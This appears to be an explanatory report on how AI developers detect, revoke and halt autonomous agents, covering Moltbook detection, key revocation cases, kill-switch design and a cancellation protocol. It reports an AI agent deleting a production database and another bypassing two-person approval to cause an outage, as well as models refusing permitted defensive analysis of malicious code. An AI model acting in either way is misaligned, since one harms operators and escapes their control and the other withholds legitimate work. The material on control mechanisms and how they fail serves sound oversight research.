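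The test can also miss autonomous agents because they don't post at every visit. If an agent visits exactly on schedule and posts with probability *p* each time, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is the square root of 1 − *p*. An agent that posts at half its visits has a coefficient of 0.71, which puts it in the unclear group. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its visits to get below 0.5 and be classed as autonomous. Li's 15.3 percent is therefore probably too low as an estimate of autonomous agents. On the other hand, a person who schedules advertisements with a simple timer would look autonomous.

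The results also changed substantially in five days. The first version, which required at least three posts per agent, classified 26.5 percent of agents as autonomous. It also found that agents that posted irregularly more often belonged to X accounts with no followers and posted more promotional material, which seemed to confirm the timing test. Both links disappeared in the larger data set. Li now regards timing, content and ownership as separate aspects of human involvement, but without those links the timing test has much less support.

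The general finding that people were behind much of what looked spontaneous remains plausible. The open database that Wiz found had let anyone post as any agent. Anti-human posts also fell from 0.43 percent of posts before the outage to 0.06 percent afterwards, which is easier to explain if a few enthusiastic owners were behind them.

A developer that restricts agents because of alarming posts may be reacting to text that people told the agents to write. In the case of the manifestos, it could have restricted thousands of agents because it thought its model had turned hostile, when a handful of owners had asked for the text. Those owners could still have written more manifestos themselves.

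The developer has better evidence than Li did because it can read the prompts and see whether a post followed a scheduled heartbeat or an owner's instruction to write about the end of humanity. The operator can disguise an instruction as a heartbeat, but few would bother. If a person dictated the post, the developer can act against that account. If agents are acting on one another's messages with nobody involved, it makes more sense to restrict the relevant tool calls for every agent on the model.

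### Why an accurate detector still flags the wrong accounts

Most customers probably don't run an agent that has joined a network, and this makes even a good detector unreliable. A hypothetical developer might have 1,000,000 accounts, of which 10,000 (1 percent) run an agent that has joined. Its detector catches 95 percent of those accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

The detector flags 9,500 of the network's 10,000 members. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 990,000 accounts, or 9,900. Only 49 percent of the 19,400 flagged accounts have joined the network, because nonmembers outnumber members 99 to 1.

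A second signal can greatly improve this. Moltbook's posts are public, so the developer could search its stored outputs for their text. Suppose this search confirms 90 percent of the members that the first detector flagged, and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the non-members it flagged. If the developer restricts only accounts with both signals, it will restrict 8,550 members and 198 non-members.

| Rule for flagging an account | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
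|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| Both signals, with independent errors | 8,550 | 198 | 98% |
| Both signals, when half of the first signal's errors also pass the second | 8,550 | 4,950 | 63% |
| Either signal, with independent errors | 9,950 | 29,502 | 25% |

The improvement depends on the two signals failing for different reasons. A researcher who studies Moltbook might paste hundreds of its posts into prompts and ask the model to repeat some of them, which would trigger both signals. Copied posts cause the same problem. Li cites an earlier analysis in which about a third of Moltbook's messages were duplicates of popular templates, so the developer should search only for long and distinctive posts. Requiring both signals also raises the number of members the developer misses from 500 to 1,450.

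The best rule depends on what happens to a flagged account. The first signal alone might be enough for sending the owner a notice or blocking one kind of tool call. It would be a poor basis for suspending accounts, since more than half of the suspended customers would have done nothing wrong. The developer can also start with a group in which membership is more common. If 10 percent of the million accounts had joined, 91 percent of those flagged by the first signal would be members.

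### Identifiers and signed requests

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if agents identified themselves. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, such as one particular agent, an identifier linked to information about it. Someone who dealt with the agent could check whether it had a safety certificate, and an investigator could find out whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and co-authors think identifiers are most justified where a system can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

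Today an agent often logs in with its owner's credentials, and the service can't tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, proposes replacing this impersonation with explicit delegation, so that the service can always distinguish the agent from its owner. The service would check that the agent is the software it claims to be and that a particular person has given it particular permissions. The paper also warns that if each vendor invents its own scheme, websites would have to support all of them, and each would have different weaknesses. Open registration is also a problem, because the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, has allowed any program to register with a server and receive credentials, which creates large numbers of anonymous clients.

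Ordinary websites need another method, because an agent that operates a browser never goes through such a login system for programs. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for this. The company that runs an agent creates a public and a private cryptographic key and publishes the public key at a known web address. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and includes the address and an expiry time. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature requires the private key, so it is harder to fake than the name a browser or bot normally sends, which any program can copy.

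Large companies adopted signing first. In 2025, Cloudflare, whose network stands in front of many websites, started accepting these signatures in its programme for verified bots, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests. That October, Amazon added a preview of signing to a browser tool for agents. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on the subject.

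Signatures only help a developer a little in finding its customers' agents on Moltbook. ChatGPT agent runs on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI can sign for it. An OpenClaw agent runs on its owner's computer, so the owner would have to create and publish a key. The signature would identify the agent's operator to Moltbook, but not the model it runs on or the account that pays for the model. Malicious operators would not sign unless platforms turned away unsigned visitors.

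An identifier would be more useful if the developer issued it. An agent could give the platform a token signed by its model's developer, containing a random number instead of a name. If the agent caused harm, the platform would report the number and the developer would look up the account. The platform would not learn the owner's identity, and the developer would not have to search everyone's prompts. But agents on local models would have no developer to issue them tokens, so a platform that required tokens would exclude these agents and their owners, who are often harmless.

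### The cost to privacy

An agent's prompts can contain its owner's email, calendar, contracts and medical bills, as well as messages from people who have no agreement with the developer. Ansari points out that monitoring each request affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't, and that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology.

The developer already receives all this text, but that only partly justifies examining it, because customers send it to get an answer. A hospital or law firm may have paid for a no-retention contract precisely so that nobody could examine it later. Hackers could also steal records kept for safety, and courts could demand them. An agent that presents the same identifier everywhere creates a related risk, because websites can combine their records into a history of what its owner reads, buys and asks. Using a different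 identifier for each site would prevent most of this, provided that only the developer could connect them.

Pipelines like the one Johnston and colleagues used reduce the intrusion but can't remove it. A developer can count the customers that have joined a network without identifying them, but to restrict those customers it has to connect each flag to an account. It can limit the intrusion by checking only tool calls for the addresses of known networks and deleting the results after a few days. This would miss agents that reach a network through an intermediate site.

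Human review is the most intrusive step, and each wrong flag extends it to a customer who has never joined a network. If the hypothetical developer's staff read the recent prompts of every account that its first detector flagged, they would read the private material of 9,900 such customers. Checking the second signal automatically before anyone reads a prompt would reduce that number to 198.

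## Revoking access to the model

A developer that has traced harmful agents to particular accounts can revoke those accounts' access to the model. Each request from the agents then returns an error. Programs that an agent started earlier may keep running, but the agent can't plan anything new until its operator gives it another model. The developer doesn't need the operator's consent or a way to contact them. It does have to decide how much access to revoke. It can cancel a single key, withdraw a model from every customer, or take one of several steps in between.

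### From one key to a whole model

| What the developer revokes | What stops | How fast | Usual contractual basis | Who loses access by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One API key | Every program that uses the key | At once | The customer's duty to keep keys secret | Harmless programs that share the key |
| One account | All the account's keys and logins | At once | The usage policy | An owner whose key a thief misused |
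| One customer organisation | Every product the organisation runs on the model | At once for a serious violation; otherwise after a notice period | The usage policy, or a cancellation clause in a custom contract | The organisation's own customers |
| One kind of login | For example, all use of subscriptions in outside tools | On a date the developer announces | The terms of the subscription | Subscribers whose agents did nothing wrong |
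| One region or nationality | All customers in that group | Within hours, if the developer can identify them | A list of supported countries, or a government order | Harmless residents, and anyone the developer places in the wrong group |
| A whole model | Every agent that runs on it | Within hours | The developer's right to withdraw a model | Every customer who used it safely |

Cancelling a key does little against an account holder who means harm, since they can create a new one in a minute. It is the right response to a stolen key, because the owner loses only the programs that used it. Suspending the whole account is effective against a malicious account holder, but it also stops any harmless agents they run.

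Most customers accept standard terms that let the developer suspend them quickly. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, which may require weeks or months of notice. The customers with the most agents can therefore be the slowest to cut off, unless their contracts let the developer skip the notice in an emergency.

Broader measures require less information about individual agents. A developer can cancel a key only if it knows which one the harmful agent uses, but it can close a type of login knowing only that many harmful agents use it. Closing the login also cuts off many people who have done nothing wrong. A regional block can affect more people than planned, as in June 2026, when Anthropic could not check customers' nationality and withdrew Claude Fable 5 from everyone. Withdrawing a model still leaves accounts open, so agents can usually continue on one of the developer's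 other models.

### Stolen keys and the OpenCode breach

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has an online service called OpenCode Console that lets a team share access to models from several developers. Console stores the team's API keys and uses them to send requests, so members never see the keys. On the night of October 16, 2026, attackers got into an older system that OpenCode was shutting down. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), OpenCode announced the next day that the breach had affected 1.4 percent of Console users and that their stored keys might have leaked. It did not give the number of accounts. Keys that people kept only on their own machines were safe.

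Several users soon found charges for requests they had never made. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* mentions one user who reported almost $450 in charges from OpenAI and Anthropic combined, another who reported more than $700 from OpenAI, and a third who reported $1,700.

OpenCode could not stop the charges itself because only the company that issued a key can cancel it, as with the OpenAI keys that leaked from Moltbook. Clubic points out that deleting a key from Console doesn't disable it. OpenCode therefore notified Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and told affected users to revoke their keys with each company directly.

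UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users* summarises the companies' accounts of their responses, which TechCrunch obtained. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised. OpenAI said it had worked with OpenCode to restore customers' access and return the credits that the attackers had used.

A company that finds a leaked key has to choose between stopping the thief quickly and keeping the owner's agents running. Safeguard, a software security firm quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, advised users to create a new key, move every program to it, revoke the old key, and then check that the old key returns an error. This order avoids an interruption, but the thief can keep spending until the old key is revoked. If the issuing company revokes the key immediately, the theft ends, but every legitimate agent using that key stops too. For a personal assistant,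 immediate revocation is probably the better choice, since a day without the assistant costs its owner less than $1,700.

The breach also shows why the account that pays for an agent is weak evidence of who runs it. If a thief used a stolen key to run agents on Moltbook, the developer would trace their posts to the victim. The developer could stop those agents by cancelling the key, whereas suspending the account would also cut off the victim.

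OpenCode called the incident part of "a large-scale distillation attack", meaning an attempt to train one model on the outputs of another. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026), also drawing on TechCrunch, reports that sceptics considered this unproven and thought it was an ordinary theft of keys. It adds that distillation requires many outputs, which leaked keys can help people obtain in countries with restricted access to American models. If that happened here, the thieves got around regional limits by using the accounts of customers who were allowed access.

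Safety restrictions also hindered OpenCode's defence. Its co-founder Dax Raad said that attackers kept trying to get into its systems for 48 hours and that the team used AI agents to respond. Some of the models began refusing to analyse malicious code. According to UA.News, OpenCode later gained access to OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified users whose models refuse such work less often. Having that access before the attack would have saved the team time.

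### Suspending a company over safety

FoloToy, a toy maker in Singapore, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025, researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, reported that Kumma had discussed sexual fetishes in detail with testers posing as children. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access. PIRG announced the suspension on November 14, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025), and FoloToy stopped selling the bear. OpenAI said its policies prohibit any use that would exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. Because the violation was so serious, OpenAI could act within days, without the long notice that a commercial dispute might require.

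Kumma soon had a model again after the suspension. AFP reported that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenAI also could not control some of the behaviour that PIRG had found. Landymore notes in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that Kumma gave tips on finding knives, pills and matches in tests with a model from the French developer Mistral. Customers could choose that model from a menu.

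FoloToy resumed sales later in November after what it called a "full week of rigorous review", and the menu then included two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Landymore concluded from this that OpenAI had restored access, but neither company answered his question about it. FoloToy also said it had strengthened its content moderation, but Landymore suspected that most of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4o with the newer model.

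FoloToy withdrew the bear, reviewed it and changed the model, apparently under pressure from the suspension. It is much less clear whether the bear was safe when it returned, because neither company published test results and OpenAI never said what FoloToy had to do to regain access. A developer that suspends an operator of agents could avoid this uncertainty by announcing the conditions for restoring access at the same time. If the operator's agents had followed instructions in malicious posts, one condition might be a test in which they read similar posts and ignore the instructions.

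### Ending a contract with Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with AI agents that run on a choice of models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI developer xAI in February 2026 and completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract to supply models to Cursor and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI would pull its models from Cursor because it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It says that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that the violation was distillation, in which xAI trained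 its own models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI also wrote that it had a new level of responsibility for how customers used its upcoming model, Astra.

The contract determined the timing, because it gave OpenAI only a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave the longest notice it could, 76 days. During that time Cursor kept the existing models but would receive no new ones. A developer that feared immediate misuse of its current models would be very unlikely to leave them in place for eleven weeks. The refusal to supply Astra took effect at once and was the part of the notice most closely connected to safety.

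Even after the full cutoff, developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). They could have installed OpenAI's Codex extension or entered their own OpenAI keys, although the keys would not have worked for autocomplete, background agents or automations. They could also have switched to another company's model. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of its users' traffic. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised to keep adding computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget, so a rival was ready to take any customers OpenAI lost.

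OpenAI extended Cursor's access to its models past November 12 without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. Users kept the OpenAI models they already had throughout. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

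OpenAI said the agreement contained stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, but did not describe those protections. It also said technical progress by both teams had made the agreement possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a customer for its data centres. Clubic relays these commercial explanations as guesses. OpenAI may also have used the threat of cancellation to get better terms, which would be a reasonable use of such a clause. The published facts fit both the commercial explanations and this one. The history of broken contracts that OpenAI cited in August had not changed by December, so the case for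 trusting SpaceX now depends on protections that nobody outside the two companies can examine.

### Closing a kind of login to OpenClaw

Until April 2026, Claude subscribers could use their subscriptions to run an OpenClaw agent at no extra charge. Anthropic ended this on April 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). Subscribers could still log in to outside tools with their Claude accounts, but they had to buy additional usage or switch to an API key, which bills by the amount of text. Anthropic gave each affected subscriber a credit worth one month's payment, offered discounts on extra usage, and refunded those who asked.

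Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason. He wrote that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", and that Anthropic was prioritizing customers of its own products and its API. This is plausible, because an agent that makes 40 calls an hour on Moltbook, at 15,000 tokens each, sends 14.4 million tokens a day without any input from its owner. The computing load would be lower where the model's servers can reuse text they have already processed, but few people who type their own questions would send nearly that many tokens.

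Anthropic did not present the change as a safety measure, and it would have been a poor one, because an agent that followed malicious instructions under a subscription could do the same with an API key if its owner paid more. Higher prices might still reduce the number of agents on a network, since owners who had connected one out of curiosity would be the first to give up. But the owners most likely to stay would be those who earn money from their agents, including spammers and thieves.

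Closing a login method could help with safety if that method gave agents something the others did not. For example, a developer might find that requests made through one method skip a filter or can't be traced to the person behind them. The developer could then move everyone to a method without that fault and keep the model available throughout.

### How operators return

A suspended operator can open a new account, perhaps under another name. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which many ordinary customers exceed. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it competes with all three companies. Those companies are well funded and had a strong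 reason to return, so the case is weak evidence about the typical OpenClaw owner, who might give up after one suspension.

Operators can also buy access from a reseller, a business that pays for the model and sells its use. Suspending the reseller cuts off all its customers, and the banned operator can move to another reseller. Ansari also lists Sybil queries among the threats from users. In these, one person spreads requests over many false identities.

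Developers could make it harder for operators to return after losing access by checking customers' identities more strictly or by blocking accounts that appear to belong to the same person. Stricter checks would deter many casual operators, but they would also turn away people without the right documents. Blocking linked accounts would sometimes shut out the wrong person, because colleagues and family members may share a computer or a payment card.

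The simplest way back into a network is to switch to another developer's model, which requires no deception. An OpenClaw owner can do this by changing a setting, and FoloToy did something similar when it moved its bear to Coze. A ban from one developer therefore has a lasting effect only if the operator needs that developer's model in particular or doesn't bother to switch.

### How many agents stop

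The effect of revoking access depends on how many agents switch to other models. In a hypothetical network of 100,000 agents, 50 percent run on models from developer A, 30 percent on models from developer B and 20 percent on local models. A revokes access for all its agents, and 60 percent of them switch, 24,000 to B's models and 6,000 to local models. The other 20,000 stop, so 80,000 agents remain.

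If A and B both revoke access, their 80,000 agents can only move to local models. Suppose only 25 percent do so, because local models need suitable hardware and take some effort to set up. These 20,000 agents join the 20,000 that were already local, so 40,000 are still running.

| | On A | On B | On local models | Still running | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revocation | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
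| A revokes alone | 0 | 54,000 | 26,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| A and B both revoke | 0 | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |

The share of agents that stop is *a* × (1 − *s*), where *a* is the share that loses access and *s* is the fraction of those that switch to another model. If A acts alone, the share is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent (20,000 agents). If B acts alone and 60 percent of its agents switch, 12,000 stop. If A and B act together, the share is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent (60,000 agents). This is almost twice the 32,000 they would stop by acting separately, because neither developer's customers can switch to the other.

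No published measurement supports these switching rates. If frameworks switched to a fallback model automatically and 90 percent of A's agents moved, A would stop only 5,000 of them. If 60 percent of the agents could move to local models after a joint revocation, 68,000 would remain and acting together would help much less.

The example also shows why B might hesitate to join. When A acts alone, B's agents on the network increase from 30,000 to 54,000, and their owners pay B. A loses that revenue, and most of the agents keep running.

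These counts matter less if the danger comes from a fault in A's own model, since none of the remaining 80,000 agents run on it.

### Objections from competitors

Developers also sell products that compete with their customers', so they can benefit from revoking access even when they have a good reason to. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, accused Anthropic of copying popular features of his software into its own closed product and then shutting out the open-source alternative. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that OpenAI's notice to Cursor made model access a competitive tool and strengthened OpenAI's own Codex. Truell objected that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026).

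Anthropic replied that it had too little capacity and was still selling OpenClaw users access. According to The Decoder, Cherny also contributed improvements to OpenClaw that lower the cost of running it on the API. Anthropic probably would not have helped OpenClaw's users save money if it wanted to destroy OpenClaw. But it openly gave priority to its own products, which subscribers could still use without paying extra, so Steinberger's complaint that the change favoured Claude Code has some merit whatever the motive. Steinberger also had an interest in the dispute, as he had joined OpenAI by then.

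OpenAI's defence appeared stronger because it could cite an admission made under oath. OpenAI also let developers use their own keys in Cursor, which a company trying to move customers to Codex might not have done. But those keys would not have worked for Cursor's background agents, a feature that competes directly with Codex.

A developer with a genuine safety reason can reduce such suspicions by applying the same rule to its own products. If it revokes access for outside tools whose agents install unknown skills, its own agents should lose that ability on the same day. It can also state what the competitor would have to change. OpenAI's August 28 notice contained no such conditions, which made it harder to tell whether SpaceX had met a safety requirement or only made a better offer.

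### Arbitrary bans and appeals

Many suspended customers receive much less explanation than Cursor did. In its public statement on FoloToy, OpenAI named the policy at issue and little else. A developer has some reason to be brief, because details could expose other people's data or help the operator avoid detection next time. But an operator who doesn't know which of ten agents caused a suspension can't fix the problem or show that the developer made a mistake.

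Customers with public influence can negotiate. Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin tried to persuade Anthropic to reverse its decision on subscriptions and, by Steinberger's account, obtained a one-week delay. SpaceX obtained a new contract. The owner of a single agent usually has to contact the support team, as OpenAI's terms of use instruct anyone who believes a suspension was an error to do. The company that imposed the ban judges the appeal, and the agent does no work in the meantime.

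The number of appeals depends largely on how carefully the developer chooses whom to suspend. If the hypothetical developer with a million accounts suspended everyone its first detector flagged, it would wrongly suspend 9,900 accounts. If all 9,900 owners appealed and each case took 20 minutes, staff would need 3,300 hours, or more than 80 working weeks for one person. If the developer required both signals, there would be 198 such appeals, which would take 66 hours, so honest customers could expect an answer within days.

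The developer could also reduce the penalty while an appeal is open. For instance, it might block tool calls from the suspended account but let the owner keep using the model for questions and writing. An owner flagged by mistake would then lose only part of the service.

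## Stopping agents that are already running

Revoking an agent's access to its model doesn't stop work that the agent has already passed to other programs and services. A mailing service will still send the messages in its queue, and a sub-agent on another company's model will carry on with its part of the job.

### One agent and two sub-agents

Suppose the owner of a lamp shop runs an agent on a developer's hosted model and asks it to prepare a sale. The agent delegates parts of the task, along with some of its permissions, to two sub-agents.

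The newsletter sub-agent runs on the same computer as the main agent and uses the same model. It has sent 300 emails and scheduled 1,700 more with a mailing service for the next morning. The stock sub-agent runs on a rented server and uses another developer's model. It has reserved 200 lamps, and the supplier will charge the shop at midnight unless someone cancels. That afternoon, the first developer learns that the main agent has followed instructions in a malicious post on Moltbook. The developer then revokes the owner's account.

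| Step | Main agent and newsletter sub-agent | Stock sub-agent | 1,700 scheduled emails | Reservation of 200 lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer revokes the account | Can't plan, but their programs still run | Running | Will go out | Supplier will charge |
| 2. The owner quits the agent framework and turns off automatic restart | Stopped | Running | Will go out | Supplier will charge |
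| 3. The owner shuts down the rented server | Stopped | Stopped | Will go out | Supplier will charge |
| 4. The owner revokes the mailing key and the supplier login | Stopped | Stopped | Will go out | Supplier will charge |
| 5. The owner cancels both jobs with the two services | Stopped | Stopped | Cancelled | Cancelled |

The developer can take only the first step, which has no lasting effect if the framework switches both agents to a fallback model. The second step fails if the owner forgets to turn off automatic restart.

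Revoking the mailing key doesn't stop the 1,700 queued emails, because this service checked the key when it accepted the job and doesn't check it again before sending. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same gap in general terms, where a credential can authorise a step that later goes ahead without another check. Other services may check again before sending, but the owner can't tell from outside whether they do.

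A sudden stop can also do harm. If the stock sub-agent had ordered the lamps twice by mistake and was about to cancel one order, shutting down its server would leave the shop to pay for both.

No step can recall the 300 emails already sent, and other completed actions do far more harm than unwanted emails. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 documented incidents with deployed AI agents. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. They conclude that what people can stop or undo depends heavily on how much an agent does between the points where a person is involved, and the operator decides that when setting up the agent. The cases come from public collections of harmful or controversial incidents, so they don't show how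 often agents take irreversible actions.

### Ending a session and removing an identity

A session is one continuous run of an agent. Ending it stops the current work, but the agent's identity (the accounts and permissions it acts under) remains until someone removes it at each service.

Many services issue a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens. South notes that long tasks need these renewals because they can outlast their first access token. If the lamp shop's owner ends a session but leaves a refresh token on the computer, the next session can use it to regain access without asking anyone. South recommends that companies manage their agents' accounts centrally, for example with SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many services. An administrator could then remove an agent from all connected services at once,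 but this would miss accounts outside the company's system, such as one that an agent opened on Moltbook by itself.

Delegation makes removal harder. South warns that when agents pass tasks to other agents, no clear mechanism narrows the permissions at each handover. The stock sub-agent may have received the supplier login with full ordering rights when it only needed to check prices, and may have passed that login to another agent.

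An agent that acts through a person's access may have no separate identity to remove. In another incident collected by Wang and colleagues, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed the two-person approval for production changes, and took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. To revoke access that an agent has inherited this way, a company may have to restrict the engineer as well.

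Ending the session is enough for an agent stuck in a harmless loop. If an agent's memory files contain malicious instructions, its owner should also withdraw its permissions until someone has cleaned the files.

### When an agent has fully stopped

Even the stop commands built into agent frameworks are unreliable. *Stop Means Stop* (Zhu and Wang) measured them and found cancelled tasks that left orphaned work behind, tasks that ran past their time limits, work that ran again, and leaks between sibling tasks. The study also evaluated a gate outside the framework that blocks a task's actions as soon as someone cancels the task.

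When another agent or service confirms a cancellation, its sub-tasks may still be running. The Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, both treat cancellation as a request, so the confirmation shows only that the recipient accepted the request or tried to carry it out.

Zhu and Wang, of the Canadian company Accentrust, propose a stricter standard called quiescence. A revoked permission is quiescent when no work that descends from it can still take effect. Their definition starts from a root, the original permission from which all later ones derive, such as the shop owner's approval of the sale. Each root has a version number *e*. Revoking the permission retires version *e* and moves the root to *e* + 1. This moment, called the cut, is permanently recorded. Each service then sets up a fence, a rule that rejects any action relying on the retired version.

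Let *b* be the point in one service's own log where its fence takes effect. The retired permission is quiescent if three conditions hold at every service on an agreed list:

- The service has accepted no action under the permission after *b*.
- Every action under the permission that was still unfinished at the cut, or that the service accepted between the cut and *b*, has a receipt and can't lead to further actions.
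- Every task, login and message that depended on the permission has ended or moved to another valid permission.

The definition compares times only within one service's log, so the services' clocks don't have to agree. It doesn't require anyone to undo earlier actions, so the shop could reach quiescence with 300 unwanted emails still in its customers' inboxes.

An agent can also work for two people. If the shop owner's business partner had separately authorised the stock sub-agent to buy lamps for a second shop, shutting it down would stop the partner's legitimate orders, but leaving it running would let it use the partner's permission to finish the revoked order.

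Zhu and Wang's protocol handles this by recording every minimal set of permissions sufficient for a piece of work, and which set the work is using. Let A be the owner's permission and B the partner's. If the sets are {A} and {B}, either permission is enough, so if A is revoked, the work may continue under B after a fresh check. If the only set is {A, B}, the work needs both, and revoking A ends it. Zhu and Wang credit an earlier work, VERA, with making explicit that revoking one grant must preserve access that rests on another valid one. The rest of their protocol deals with messages sent under the old permission, which could still arrive even after the protocol has determined who keeps access.

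### The six steps of the protocol

1. **Cut.** The system that issued the permission retires it and creates nothing new under it. It also freezes the list of services to check and the list *F* of messages already sent between them under the permission.
2. **Trace.** The protocol finds every task, login, timer and reservation that is using the retired permission.
3. **Fence.** Each service begins to reject actions under the permission. Until its fence is in place, work authorised earlier can still go through.
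4. **Match messages.** Every message has a unique label and must reach exactly one end: a listed service accepts it, a fence rejects it, or it expires.
5. **Certify.** Each service signs a statement of what it blocked, what it had already accepted and what it doesn't know.
6. **Combine.** A verifier compares the statements and returns one of three verdicts.

The matching in step 4 catches messages in transit that separate checks would miss. One service may correctly report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another may correctly report an empty inbox just before that message arrives. Both look idle even though work is still moving between them. If *S* is the set of messages sent and *R* is the set whose outcome is known, the protocol requires *S* = *F* = *R*. It compares individual labels because the totals could still match if one message were lost and another duplicated.

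The verdict is "not quiescent" if the verifier has evidence of live work, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. It is "quiescent" only if the evidence is complete. Waiting longer never changes an "indeterminate" verdict to "quiescent".

### Tests of the protocol

Zhu and Wang tested a working version in 17 cases on a local system. In the central comparison, a worker program scheduled an action, received and confirmed a cancellation, then attempted the action anyway.

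| Measure taken | Cases | Late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cut without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut and fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
| Cut and fence, then a restart | 1 | Rejected |
| Cut and fence, with a program that had loaded its data before the cut | 1 | Rejected |

The other ten cases included unfinished messages, a service that gave no information and a move to a second permission. All 17 ended as the protocol predicted. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide an error.

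The comparison shows that the fence blocked the late action, since cancelling the task or retiring the permission alone did not block it. It doesn't show how often real agents act after confirming a cancellation, because the test program always did. The tests also contacted no outside services, and the protected actions were only entries in a file.

The main obstacle to using the protocol is that each service has to build a fence, keep a reliable log and sign statements about that log. An ordinary mailing service or lamp supplier has little reason to do this for one customer's agent. If a service provides neither a fence nor reliable records, the verdict stays indeterminate. The list of services must also be complete, which is hard to ensure for an OpenClaw agent that can install a new skill and contact services its owner has never heard of. The protocol is therefore most practical inside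 a company that runs its own services.

### OpenAI's Control Room

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced a system for stopping its own research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system tracks every research job that uses a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. It does not cover customers' agents.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a running job. When a researcher starts a job, its code registers with Control Room and receives an identifier linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run. The job sends this identifier with each request to a model. Before answering, the inference engine, which runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop,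 the engine rejects the job's requests.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the jobs' code themselves and change it often. The code that serves the models is more uniform, so a stop there doesn't depend on each experiment's code responding to a command. Stops are delayed because the engines handle too many requests to check permission for each one, so they cache recent permissions and reuse them. According to OpenAI's definition, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, the 35 seconds are a maximum and start when Control Room receives the order. The company is working to reduce the delay to zero.

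CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the job's own program may keep running after a stop. The program could still execute a script that the model wrote a minute earlier. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not released independent test results or said how often it has used the system.

If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this applied only to research on frontier models at launch, and OpenAI planned to extend it within days. The rule suits research, where an interruption mostly just delays work. In a customer-facing service, a fault in one control system would cut off every agent, including those that emergency services rely on.

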